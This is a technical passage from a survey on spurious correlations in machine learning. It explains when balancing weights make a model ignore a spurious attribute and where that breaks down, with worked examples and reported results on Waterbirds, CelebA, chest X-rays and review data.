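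*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) calls an association purely spurious if, given the core part and the attribute, the rest of the input provides no further information about the label. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this is common in the standard benchmarks, on the evidence that simple balancing does well on them. That evidence is indirect, since a model can do much better than ERM without becoming invariant. The condition usually fails when the input causes the label, as when readers judge a review helpful because of its text. The next section covers such cases.

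### Groups must look the same in use

The argument that the minimiser ignores s concerns only the training data. For its loss to stay the same in deployment, P(x | y, a) must also be the same there as in training. If a hospital in the clinical-notes example adopted a new template, its notes would change even among patients with the same label, so this would not be a correlation shift.

If only the backgrounds change, a predictor that uses only the bird has the same loss as before. But minimising a loss determines a model's output only for inputs that can occur under Q. If Q includes only forest and lake backgrounds, two models can both achieve the minimum and agree on every image from Q, yet disagree on birds in snow. The guarantee therefore covers new combinations of familiar birds and backgrounds, but not unfamiliar backgrounds.

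The label frequencies must also stay fixed. If waterbirds become more common, the model still ignores the background, but its threshold is no longer the best one, and its average loss changes unless the two labels are equally hard to predict. Puli and colleagues point out that if the new label frequencies are known in advance, one can first weight each training example by its label's new frequency divided by the old one, and then balance as usual.

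### The loss must be close to its minimum

The guarantee describes the exact minimiser with unlimited data, and a small shortfall matters more than one might expect. Take the reweighted minimiser from the two-feature example and give s a small coefficient:

log-odds of y = +1 given c and s = 1.39c + 0.1s

Under Q, the log loss of this model is only 0.0008 above the minimum of 0.5004, but its loss is 0.47 in the majority groups and 0.53 in the minority groups. A small coefficient on the spurious feature lowers the loss on one half of the balanced data almost as much as it raises the loss on the other half, so the average barely changes. The gap between the groups grows in proportion to the coefficient, while the excess loss under Q grows with its square. A low loss under Q is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the spurious feature, and the losses of the separate groups are far more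 informative.

Schrouff and colleagues give an approximate version of the guarantee that avoids this problem by requiring a model's loss to be within ε/2 of the ideal model's under every correlation shift. The proof uses the fact that the ideal model's loss is the same under all these shifts, so the other model's loss can vary by at most ε. Balancing alone does not ensure that a trained model comes this close to the ideal. Limited data can prevent it, as can a network that fits every training example.

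### Models too simple to express the best predictor

So far the model could output any function of the input, but a linear model is more restricted. If the true relationship between c and y is curved, no choice of coefficients gives P(y | c), and the model is misspecified. Misspecified models often use an irrelevant variable to make up for what they cannot express, so we should check whether weighting still works.

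Under the factorisation at the start of this section, it does. Let the model's output be b + u·c + v·s, where b is the intercept and u and v are the coefficients of the core and spurious parts. Let the loss ℓ be convex in the output, as log loss and squared loss are. Summing Q over the attribute gives

Q(c, s, y) = P(y) · P(c | y) · [Σₐ P(a) · P(s | a)]

so under Q the spurious part is independent of the core part and the label jointly. One can therefore fix c and y, average over s first, and compare the result with a model that leaves s out:

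E_Q[ℓ(b + u·c + v·s, y)]
= E_(c,y)[ E_s[ℓ(b + u·c + v·s, y)] ]
≥ E_(c,y)[ ℓ(b + u·c + v·E[s], y) ]
= E_Q[ℓ(b′ + u·c, y)], where b′ = b + v·E[s]

The second line uses the independence. The third uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The last line absorbs the constant v·E[s] into the intercept. So for every linear model that uses s, there is one that does not use it and has a loss at least as low. If the loss is strictly convex, as log loss and squared loss are, the model without s has a strictly lower loss unless v·s never varies.

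The derivation does not use the true relationship between c and y, so it also holds for misspecified models. In the two-feature example, s has mean zero under Q, so the intercept does not change, and setting the coefficient of s to zero turns the ERM predictor into the reweighted minimiser. The result also holds under the usual penalties on large coefficients, provided that they exclude the intercept, because setting v to zero can only reduce them.

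Even without convexity, some model that ignores s does at least as well as any model that uses it. For any fixed value of s, the model is a linear function of c with intercept b + v·s. Its overall loss is an average over those fixed values, so fixing s at the value with the lowest loss does at least as well. Convexity gives a specific intercept, and strict convexity rules out ties. Ties are common when the loss is the error rate, for example. In the two-feature example, log-odds of 1.39c + 0.5s give the same decisions as 1.39c.

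The other assumptions are harder to drop. Without an intercept, the model cannot absorb the constant v·E[s]. If most of the birds are landbirds, it may then keep a nonzero coefficient on s to account for that imbalance.

Independence from the core part is also necessary, so the weaker assumption of Makar and colleagues is not enough for a linear model. Suppose that c is −1, 0 or +1, that the label is positive when c is −1 or +1, and that s = |c| + a. A flexible model predicts the label from c and ignores s. A linear model cannot represent this U-shaped relationship between c and the label, but s rises with |c|, so the model gives s a positive coefficient even in balanced data, and its predictions vary with the attribute.

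Finally, the derivation assumes that the model has separate coefficients for c and s. A linear model on raw pixels has one coefficient per pixel, and there may be no set of pixel weights that removes the background's contribution and keeps the bird's. The last layer of a neural network has the same problem with the features it receives from earlier layers. Schrouff and colleagues suspect this is why retraining only the last layer on balanced data has worked for networks pretrained on large datasets but not for others.

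### Risk invariance and separation

With R(y, a) again as the expected loss in one group, a model's overall loss under a correlation shift with new attribute frequencies P_t(a | y) is

R_t = Σ_y P(y) · [P_t(a=0 | y) · R(y, 0) + P_t(a=1 | y) · R(y, 1)]

The new frequencies can be anything between 0 and 1, so R_t is the same for every shift exactly when R(y, 0) = R(y, 1) for both labels. Risk invariance therefore means that the average loss among examples with the same label does not depend on the attribute. One can check this by measuring the average loss in each group, without collecting data from a shifted distribution.

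Separation, a stronger property from the fairness literature, requires the model's predictions to be independent of the attribute given the label. For each label, the whole distribution of predictions must match across attribute values, not just the average loss. Makar and D'Amour prove that separation implies risk invariance, because equal distributions of predictions give equal average losses. Tan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for texts from different sources, showing that under separation the formula for how often the model makes each prediction does not include the link between source and label.

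The converse is not true in general, because two different sets of probabilities can have the same average loss. It does hold for yes-or-no decisions judged by error rate, because a group's error rate then determines how often the model gives each answer.

The reweighted minimiser satisfies both properties when the conditions of Proposition 4.2 hold. Its prediction depends only on c, and c is independent of a conditional on y. In the coloured-noise experiment, the average prediction for images with the same label differed between the two colours by 0.54 before balancing and by 0.02 after.

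Separation differs from demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of the attribute without conditioning on the label. Makar and D'Amour prove that the best risk-invariant predictor violates demographic parity whenever the label and attribute are correlated. In Waterbirds, for example, a classifier that identified every bird correctly would predict "waterbird" for 1.6% of the training images on land and 85.2% of those on water, so forcing the two rates to match would make it misclassify some birds.

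Makar and D'Amour tested these ideas on X-rays from a pool of 21,232 studies. As in the earlier pneumonia experiment, the training data strongly linked the disease to being a woman. They varied the strength and direction of that link across six test sets. An ordinary network scored best when the test data resembled the training data, but its score fell quickly as the correlation changed. A network trained with balancing weights and an additional penalty scored lower than the ordinary one on familiar data but higher on the test sets least like the training data. A penalty that enforced demographic parity without weights overcorrected.

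Neither property guarantees that a model ignores the background. Counterfactual invariance, the stricter property that Veitch and colleagues study, requires the prediction for each image to stay the same if its attribute were different. Suppose that every photograph has a speck of dust on the left or the right at random, and a model answers "waterbird" if the speck is on the left of a water scene or the right of a land scene. The model gives that answer half the time on either background, so it satisfies separation, but swapping the background would flip every answer. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes, 2023) shows that such independence conditions do not limit how far a model can be from counterfactual invariance. The reweighted minimiser is counterfactually invariant if changing the attribute would leave the core part of each image unchanged.

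### The best worst case

Even a model that ignores its input has risk invariance, so the property is not valuable on its own. The log losses of three predictors in the two-feature example show what else is needed. As before, q is the probability that s agrees with the label.

| Predictor | Majority groups | Minority groups | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.10 | 1.67 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 1.51 |
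| Reweighted minimiser | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A predictor is minimax if its highest loss over all correlation shifts is as low as possible. Write f_Q for the reweighted minimiser and f for any other predictor. If f_Q is risk-invariant, then

highest loss of f ≥ loss of f under Q ≥ loss of f_Q under Q = highest loss of f_Q

The first step holds because Q is one of the possible shifts, the second because f_Q is the best predictor under Q, and the third because f_Q has the same loss under every shift. Any predictor that beats f_Q on some shifts must therefore do at least as badly as f_Q on another.

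Veitch and colleagues prove a similar result for the best counterfactually invariant predictor, provided that the association is purely spurious and overlap holds. In their argument, if a predictor gains from the spurious part on some combinations of label and attribute, it loses on the same combinations with the labels flipped. Overlap ensures that examples of the flipped combinations exist, so a shift can make them common.

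Puli and colleagues use a different benchmark, a predictor that ignores the image. They show that the balanced predictor never does worse than this benchmark when the label and the attribute are independent given the image under Q. Their minimax result also assumes that every other predictor trained on correlated data does worse than the benchmark under some shift. This assumption is demanding, and it fails in the two-feature example, where a predictor trained with s agreeing with the label 60% of the time has a loss of at most 0.64, compared with 0.69 for the benchmark. The three-step argument does not need this assumption.

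The minimax criterion suits someone who doesn't know what the correlation will be when the model is used. If the correlation is known, a predictor that exploits it does better. At q = 0.1 in the two-feature example, a predictor that treats s as evidence for the opposite label is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the reweighted minimiser.

Sun and colleagues developed a method for this situation. They train a model to predict the label and the attribute together, estimate how often each combination occurs in the new setting from unlabelled inputs, and adjust the model's probabilities to match. On Colored MNIST and chest X-rays, ERM's performance fell steadily as the correlation moved away from its training value, while the invariant models' performance stayed flat. The adapted models did better than the invariant ones, most of all where the new correlation was strong in either direction.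 The method needs a sample of inputs from the new setting and relies on the same assumption that each group looks the same there as in training.

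## Data for which balancing is not enough

Balancing weights always make the recorded attribute independent of the label, but a model trained on the weighted data can still rely on the attribute or lose accuracy unnecessarily. This can happen when one feature combines information about the label and the attribute, when another attribute is also correlated with the label, or when the features cause the label rather than the reverse. Schrouff and colleagues built a test for each case.

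Two of the tests modify the coloured-noise digits from the previous section, where balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%. In the entangled version, the noise is red if the label and the attribute are both 0, and blue otherwise. In the other version, the attribute alone sets the noise colour, but each image also has a green cross on the left or right. The cross is on one side for 80% of the images with label 0 and on the other side for 90% of those with label 1. The researchers balanced the noise colour but not the position of the cross.

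In the remaining test, a language model predicts from the text of Amazon clothing reviews whether readers voted them helpful. The researchers flipped some labels at random according to a hidden variable, which also influenced whether they added "xxxx" or "yyyy" to common words such as "the" and "my".

| Data | Balanced by | Accuracy on own distribution | Accuracy when attributes are unrelated to label | Worst-group accuracy |
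| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, coloured noise | label and colour | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Digits, entangled noise | label and attribute | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Digits, noise and cross | label and colour | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Reviews | label only | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews | label and suffix | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |

### Entangled features

A bear's fur colour depends on both its species and its habitat, so a classifier can't use the colour to identify the species without also picking up the habitat. Puli and colleagues give an example of such mixing that can be solved by hand. The label y is a number with mean 0 and variance 1, the spurious attribute z is also a number, and the model receives two features:

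x₁ = y − z + noise of variance 1.5
x₂ = y + z + noise of variance 0.5

Suppose that in the weighted data z is independent of y and has variance 0.5. Then x₁ has variance 3, x₂ has variance 2, their covariance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and each has covariance 1 with y. The coefficients with the lowest squared error solve

3b₁ + 0.5b₂ = 1
0.5b₁ + 2b₂ = 1

which gives b₁ ≈ 0.26 and b₂ ≈ 0.43. The reweighted minimiser is therefore

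0.26x₁ + 0.43x₂ ≈ 0.70y + 0.17z + noise

The learned predictor still contains z, even though z on its own is useless for predicting y. Equal coefficients would cancel z, but they would give more weight to x₁, the noisier feature. As long as z is unrelated to y, leaving a little of it in the prediction adds less error than the extra noise would.

The sum x₁ + x₂ equals 2y plus noise and contains no z. The best predictor of y from this sum is (x₁ + x₂)/3. To compare the two predictors, let z = k·y + noise of variance 0.5, where k sets the strength and direction of the correlation between y and z. The table shows their squared errors for three values of k.

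| Predictor | k = 1 | k = 0 | k = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM, trained at k = 1 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Reweighted minimiser | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Best predictor that also receives z | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The reweighted minimiser is better than ERM at k = 0 and k = −1, but its error still depends on k, and the sum has a lower error when k is below about −0.26. If z can be measured when the model is in use, the simplest solution is to supply it to the model, which can then subtract z from both features. This gives a lower error than the sum for every k.

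Under log loss, which also penalises unjustified confidence, the model that minimises loss on the reweighted data does worse than one that ignores both features when k is below about −2.1 or above 5.6. Puli and colleagues give limits of −1 and 5, and coefficients of 0.2 and 0.4, because their calculation treats the errors in x₁ and x₂ as independent, although both contain z.

Entanglement also makes the attribute's own distribution matter, whereas in the previous section it cancelled out. Ordinary balancing weights applied to data with k = 1 would leave z with a variance of 1.5 instead of 0.5. The minimiser would then be 0.30x₁ + 0.38x₂, which contains only 0.09z, because a given coefficient on z adds more to the loss when z varies more.

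The entangled digits have a similar structure. Suppose that y and z are independent coin flips and that the only feature is 1 if either of them is 1. When the feature is 1, three combinations are equally likely and two of them have y = 1, so the best estimate of the probability that y = 1 is 2/3. When the feature is 0, y must be 0. These predictions have an average log loss of 0.48 on balanced data. If z becomes 1 for nearly every example with y = 0, their loss rises to 0.75, which is worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%.

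Worst-group accuracy in Schrouff and colleagues' test was zero partly because the test images included a combination of label and noise colour that was absent from training. Red noise appeared only with label 0 in training, but in the test images the noise colour depended only on the attribute, so about a quarter of them combined label 1 with red noise. The networks misclassified almost all of these. The test therefore changed how the images in a group look as well as how common each group is, and a correlation shift alone would probably have reduced accuracy less.

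### Uncorrelating representations

To address this, Puli and colleagues predict from a representation r(x), a summary of the input chosen so that y and z are independent given r(x) in the balanced data. They call such a representation uncorrelating. The sum x₁ + x₂ has this property, but the full pair (x₁, x₂) does not, because also knowing z would reduce the error in predicting y from 0.30 to 0.27.

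The best prediction from an uncorrelating representation is the same whatever the value of z, so one can calculate it with z held at any value that is possible given r:

Q(y | r) = P(y) · P(r | y, z) / Σ_y′ P(y′) · P(r | y′, z)

A correlation shift changes neither P(y) nor P(r | y, z), so this formula still holds after the shift. Puli and colleagues' guarantee from the previous section, that the prediction never does worse than ignoring the input, therefore also holds for r. This is because the advantage in log loss is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are and are never negative.

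This guarantee alone is weak. The difference x₂ − x₁ equals 2z plus noise, so it is also uncorrelating but useless for predicting y. Puli and colleagues therefore look for the uncorrelating representation with the most information about the label in the balanced data. They prove that this representation is at least as good as any other under every correlation shift, provided that some uncorrelating representation is "maximally blocking". This means that once that representation and z are known, no other uncorrelating representation adds information about y.

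Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD) has two steps. The first produces balanced data, either by weighting or by generating new examples. In the weighting version, a model learns to predict the label y from the non-causal feature z, and each example gets the weight P(y)/P(y | z), which equals the balancing weight. This works even if z is a block of pixels, which has too many possible values to count the examples in each group. A network that had memorised its training labels would assign each of them a probability of 1, and the resulting weights would leave the correlation in place. NuRD therefore splits the data into parts and computes the weights for each part with a model trained on the others.

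The second step trains the representation and the predictor together to maximise

weighted log-likelihood of y given r(x) − λ · I(y, r(x); z)

Here I is mutual information, which is zero only if z is independent of the pair (y, r(x)). λ sets the strength of the penalty. A second network, the critic, estimates I by learning to distinguish real combinations of y, r(x) and z from combinations with z shuffled. Training alternates between the critic and the predictor.

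The penalty is stricter than the definition of an uncorrelating representation, because it also requires r to be independent of z. Without this requirement, training can get stuck on representations like x₂ − x₁. But the requirement can also make predictions worse. In another of the paper's examples, a feature agrees with the label 90% of the time when z is negative and 50% of the time when z is positive, and the input reveals the sign of z. An uncorrelating representation can use the sign so that predictions rely on the feature only when z is negative, which gives a log loss of 0.51 in balanced data. A representation that satisfies the stricter condition can't use the feature at all, which leaves the loss at 0.69.

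Puli and colleagues tested NuRD on data whose correlation reversed between training and testing. For Waterbirds, they made a new split in which 90% of the birds in each class had the matching background. For pneumonia, they took 90% of the diseased X-rays from one hospital collection and 90% of the healthy ones from another. They used the border of each image as z in both datasets. The table shows accuracy for the weighting version of NuRD.

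| Data | ERM, training correlation | ERM, reversed | NuRD, training correlation | NuRD, reversed | Reference, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated mixed features | 84% | 39% | 71% | 58% | 62% (best linear uncorrelating representation) |
| Coloured digits | 90% | 10% | 75% | 75% | 75% (best possible without colour) |
| Waterbirds | 91% | 66% | 85% | 83% | 90% (trained on balanced backgrounds) |
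| Chest X-rays | 89% | 37% | 75% | 61% | none |

The generating version did about as well on the simulated data but reached only 68% on the digits and 41% on the X-rays. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on its images did no better than chance on real photographs. All these comparisons are with ERM, so they do not show how much the penalty added to what the weights would have achieved alone. The simulated data and the X-rays are the most relevant to entanglement, since a scanner affects the whole image, including the lungs. Puli and colleagues consider the X-ray accuracy too low for clinical use.

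### A second attribute

To see what happens when only one of two attributes is balanced, add another spurious feature t to the two-feature example. Like s, it agrees with the label 90% of the time, and it is independent of c and s given the label. Weighting by s removes only the contribution of s:

log-odds of y = +1 given c, s and t = c · ln 4 + s · 0 + t · ln 9 ≈ 1.39c + 2.20t

The model now relies on t. It is right 90% of the time in each of the four groups defined by the label and s, so its worst-group accuracy is 90%, compared with 80% for a model that relies on the core feature. If the correlation with t reverses, its accuracy drops to 10%. This problem can't be detected from worst-group accuracy unless the groups are also defined by t.

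If s and t are related within each label, balancing one also changes the other's correlation with the label. Suppose that the majority examples for s make up 90% of the data, and that t agrees with the label in 80% of them and in all of the minority examples. Before weighting, t agrees with the label in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 100% = 82% of the data. Weighting the two groups equally raises this to 90%, so removing one spurious correlation strengthens the other. If t agreed with the label in only 20% of the minority examples, the same weighting would lower its agreement from 74% to 50% and remove both correlations.

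For the digits with a cross, accuracy fell from 77% to 65% when the researchers made both attributes unrelated to the label. They concluded that the networks were relying on the cross. They also cite a 2019 study of real images, in which Wang and colleagues found that balancing did not stop models from amplifying gender bias. Wang and colleagues suspected that unrecorded attributes were the cause, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues later confirmed this.

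If every attribute is recorded, the same formula can balance them together:

w = P(y) · P(a₁, …, a_k) / P(y, a₁, …, a_k)

Balancing many attributes at once is difficult because there are so many groups. Ten binary attributes and a binary label make 2,048 groups, many of which may be empty. Tan and colleagues raise the same problem for a single attribute with many rare values, such as a patient's other illnesses or medications, because the rarest value limits how much data remains after subsampling.

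### Tasks in which the features cause the label

Balancing relies on the core feature being independent of the attribute given the label. This independence usually fails in causal tasks, in which the core feature influences the label. Predicting whether readers will find a review helpful is a causal task, because the text influences their votes. Identifying birds from photographs is an anti-causal task, in which the label causes the core feature, because a bird's species determines how it looks.

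Suppose a review is either well written (c = 1) or not (c = 0), its attribute a is also 0 or 1, and c and a are independent and evenly split. The quality of the writing affects the votes, and a hidden variable affects both the votes and the attribute. Among helpful reviews, those with the attribute value associated with unhelpful votes are then more likely to be well written, since something else must explain their helpful votes. The next table gives one set of probabilities with this structure.

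| Writing | Attribute | Probability of "helpful" in original data | In balanced data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c = 1 | a = 1 | 90% | 79% |
| c = 1 | a = 0 | 50% | 70% |
| c = 0 | a = 1 | 50% | 30% |
| c = 0 | a = 0 | 10% | 21% |

The last column follows from a general formula for a model that can infer the attribute from its input:

log-odds of y under Q, given c and a = log-odds under P, given c and a + log-odds of y − log-odds of y given a

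Reweighting removes the information that the attribute gives about the label on its own. In an anti-causal task with unmixed features, the attribute gives the same amount of information once the core feature is known, so reweighting removes all of it. In this example, the attribute gives more information once the core feature is known. Among well-written reviews, the log-odds of the label differ by 2.20 between the two attribute values, and reweighting removes only 1.69 of that difference, so the reweighted minimiser still uses the attribute.

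If the hidden variable stopped influencing the attribute, the best predictor would give well-written reviews a 70% chance and the others 30%, for a log loss of 0.611. The reweighted minimiser would have a loss of 0.623, a small difference that unlimited data would not remove.

Weighting can do more harm when the attribute affects the label through the core feature. Suppose that 80% of the examples with a = 1 have c = 1, compared with 20% of those with a = 0, and that the label agrees with c 80% of the time regardless of the attribute. Once c is known, the attribute adds no information about the label, so using it would not improve ERM's predictions. In the balanced data, however, an example with c = 1 has a 65% chance of a positive label if a = 1 and an 89% chance if a = 0, so weighting leads the model to rely on the attribute when ordinary training would not.

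In the review experiment, balancing both label and suffix raised worst-group accuracy from 9% to 40% and made accuracy nearly the same on the two test distributions. Schrouff and colleagues note as a drawback that accuracy on each model's own distribution fell from 65.8% to 57.4%, but those figures come from different distributions, and the suffix helps in only one of them. On data where the suffix is unrelated to the label, the fully balanced model was slightly more accurate (58.3% against 55.8%). The comparison with penalised models below is better evidence that balancing loses useful information.

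*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (Sakurai and Yamanishi, 2026) uses balancing weights as a baseline on data from US law schools, where a classifier uses grades and demographic data, including race, to predict whether a candidate passed the bar exam. With balancing, accuracy stayed at 92% for white candidates but fell from 75.5% to 59.2% for non-white candidates. Among non-white candidates who had failed, the share predicted to pass rose from 39% to 99%.

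The formula above explains the direction of this change. The reported accuracies imply that about 59% of the non-white candidates in the test set passed, compared with 90% of all candidates. If the training data were similar, weighting added about 1.87 to the log-odds of passing for every non-white candidate, which raises a 20% chance to 62%. The formula also fits their experiment on toxic online comments. Comments that mentioned Black people were labelled toxic more often than other comments, so weighting lowered their predicted toxicity, and the model detected 25% of the toxic ones, down from 47%.

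Sakurai and Yamanishi ran each experiment once and do not discuss causal direction. Their test data kept the original correlation, and weighting can reduce accuracy on such data in anti-causal tasks too. The results therefore show how large the drop in accuracy can be, but not how much of it occurs because the features cause the label.

### Why balancing is not the same as deleting an edge

A causal graph represents each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow, or edge. Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing the data is not always equivalent to deleting the edges that create the spurious correlation and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged (Proposition 5.1).

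In the review example, deleting the edge from the hidden variable to the attribute would leave the writing independent of the attribute, as it was in the original data. Balancing instead gives

Q(c | a) = Σ_y P(c | y, a) · P(y)

which depends on a because P(c | y, a) does. With the probabilities in the table, 40% of the reviews with a = 1 are well written after weighting, compared with 60% of those with a = 0. Both figures were 50% before. Schrouff and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation. After resampling, a statistical test found no significant association between label and attribute (p = 0.34) but a clear one between core feature and attribute (p < 0.0001).

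Balancing and deleting the edge give the same distribution for the plain coloured-noise digits, because the core feature there depends only on the label. This means P(c | y, a) = P(c | y), so the sum reduces to P(c).

### When an independence penalty helps

Whether a task is causal or anti-causal matters when training includes a penalty that pushes the model's predictions to be independent of the attribute. Veitch and colleagues recommend penalizing dependence given the label for anti-causal tasks and unconditional dependence for causal ones. In the original data, a predictor that uses only the core feature satisfies the right independence condition, so the penalty does not discourage it. After balancing, that predictor may violate the condition, and the penalty may then discourage it.

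| Structure | Recommended condition on predictions | Without balancing | After balancing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-causal, unmixed features | independent of a given y | works | harmless but unnecessary |
| Anti-causal, entangled features | independent of a given y | works | helps |
| Anti-causal, second attribute | independent of a given y | does not solve the problem | can make it worse |
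| Causal | independent of a | works | discards useful information |

Schrouff and colleagues tested these cases with a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. The penalty changed little on the balanced digits with plain coloured noise. On the entangled digits, a moderate penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and nearly closed the gap between the two test distributions.

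On the digits with a cross, the penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance level, and the researchers suspect that the networks learned to rely only on the cross. The penalty cannot prevent this. In the example with s and t, a model that follows t makes predictions independent of s given the label, so it fully satisfies the penalty's condition.

On the reviews, a medium or strong penalty without balancing gave nearly constant accuracy across different correlations. After balancing, medium penalties made accuracy vary more, and overall accuracy was lower than with similar penalties on the original data. This fits the example above, where weighting associates the quality of the writing with the attribute, so the penalty discourages the model from using that quality. Some of the loss in accuracy may instead come from having less training data, since the researchers balanced their datasets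 mostly by discarding examples.

These are small tests on partly artificial data, and penalties have been less successful on real text. Tan and colleagues compared 18 training methods on their three mixed-source text datasets. In the training data, 20% of examples from one source and 80% from the other had positive labels, and the test data reversed these rates. They tuned each method separately and repeated the final runs with five random seeds. The table gives worst-group accuracy on this test data for five of the methods.

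| Method | Substance abuse | Hospital mortality | Hate speech | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Balancing by discarding examples | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Balancing by repeating examples | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The two balancing methods had the highest averages of all 18. On three more datasets, with sex, race or genre as the attribute, they again improved consistently on ERM, while most other methods gave small and uneven gains. But worst-group accuracy for hospital mortality stayed below one half. It is not possible to tell from the scores alone whether this was due to entangled features, other attributes or a hard prediction problem, although Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate the features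 of a text that reflect its label from those that reflect its source. The comparison tested penalties and balancing as alternatives, so it does not show whether a penalty would help after balancing.

### Finding out which problem is present

If the core feature and the other inputs are separate columns in a table, the conditions in the previous section can be checked directly. A core feature that is independent of the attribute among examples with the same label usually indicates an anti-causal task. In a causal task, the core feature may be independent of the attribute overall but not within each label. With images, the causal direction must be determined from knowledge of the subject, and other problems must be inferred from how models behave.

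Schrouff and colleagues showed this on CelebA. They assumed the task was anti-causal, trained VGG networks, a standard family of image-recognition models, and tested them all on balanced data. The last two columns show how well a second classifier could recover gender from the network's internal representation, and how much the average prediction differed between men and women with the same hair colour.

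| Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Recovery of gender | Difference in predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 86.8% | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 70.9% | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, pretrained network | 87.4% | 72.6% | 74.0% | 0.111 |
| Original data with MMD penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 63.0% | 0.001 |

Balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy but left it well below the average. The networks may have fallen short because they had learned poor features, so the researchers tried networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy improved, but the difference in predictions hardly changed, so they looked for another explanation.

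They then trained on the original data with the penalty. If entanglement were the problem, a moderate penalty should have improved worst-group accuracy, as it did for the digits. Instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 15% while overall accuracy levelled off, which they took as a sign of a second attribute. They found no obvious candidate among CelebA's other recorded attributes. They suggest that several small correlations may add up, or that the attribute responsible is unrecorded.

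The penalty test is not conclusive, because a strong enough penalty can produce a model that predicts "not blond" for almost every image, whatever the structure of the data. Such a model would also treat men and women alike, do badly on blond people and have fairly high overall accuracy if most people in the test set are not blond. Checking accuracy separately for blond men and blond women would help to detect this, because it would be low for both.

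## What limited data do to the best choice of weights

More data would not fix the failures in the previous section. A small sample causes a different problem, even when the label, the attribute and the core feature have the right structure. Balancing weights give an unbiased estimate of the loss under Q, but the estimate can be noisy, especially when a few examples carry large weights.

### How large weights add noise

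A sample of 1,000 from the two-feature example contains about 900 majority and 100 minority examples. The weights give each set half of the total, so the weighted loss is

½ · (average loss of 900 majority examples) + ½ · (average loss of 100 minority examples)

If individual losses vary around the same mean with variance σ², the variance of this estimate is

σ² · (0.25/900 + 0.25/100) = σ²/360

The minority examples contribute nine-tenths of it. A sample of 1,000 drawn from Q itself would have a variance of σ²/1,000.

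This noise also affects what the model learns. On average the core feature c is right for 80 of the 100 minority examples, but 84 would not be unusual. If c is right for exactly 80% of the majority examples in the same sample, the fitted model is

log-odds of y = +1 given c and s ≈ 1.52c + 0.09s

The model has again learned to use the spurious feature, by chance. Across samples of this size, the coefficient of s varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.08. In the earlier example, a coefficient of 0.1 produced a gap of 0.06 between the losses of the majority and minority groups. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.008 would take 100,000 examples.

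### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average with the same variance. A weighted average of independent losses has variance σ² · Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)², and setting this equal to σ²/n_eff gives

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

When the weights average one, the effective sample size is n divided by the mean squared weight. In the two-feature example the mean squared weight is 0.9 × 0.556² + 0.1 × 5² ≈ 2.78, so the effective sample size is about 36% of n. More generally, if the label and the attribute are each evenly split and agree with probability q, the effective sample size is 4q(1 − q) times n. That is 64% of n at q = 0.8, 19% at q = 0.95 and 4% at q = 0.99.

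Survey statisticians use the same measure. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting survey samples, calls the increase in variance Kish's design effect. *FOSSIL* (2025) applies the formula to model training, where the usual guarantees about performance on new data depend on the effective sample size instead of n.

| Data | Weights | Examples | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size |
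| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-feature example | balancing | 1,000 | 2.78 | 360 |
| Waterbirds | balancing | 4,795 | 4.02 | 1,192 |
| Waterbirds | uniform groups | 4,795 | 7.35 | 652 |
| CelebA | balancing | 162,770 | 1.38 | 118,000 |
| CelebA | uniform groups | 162,770 | 8.07 | 20,200 |

Uniform group weights lose more information than balancing weights, especially in CelebA, where they give the 1,387 blond men a quarter of the total weight. They still preserve more information than subsampling, which keeps only 224 images of Waterbirds and 5,548 of CelebA.

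The largest weight matters too. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) bounds the error of a weighted loss for one fixed model whose losses lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − t, the error is at most

2 · w_max · ln(2/t) / (3n) + √(2 · (mean squared weight − L²) · ln(2/t) / n)

where w_max is the largest weight and L is the expected weighted loss. For a model with a 20% error rate and the 1,000 examples above, the bound at 95% probability is 0.15, compared with 0.09 for an unweighted sample of the same size.

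The effective sample size is a rule of thumb. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) trace its use in simulation to a 1992 report by Kong and list the approximations behind it. One is that the formula ignores which quantity is being estimated. The 1,000 weighted examples are worth 360 balanced ones for estimating the loss of the reweighted minimiser, but about 460 for estimating the loss of the ERM predictor. The second figure is higher because much of the variation in the ERM predictor's loss is between groups, and the weights fix each group's share.

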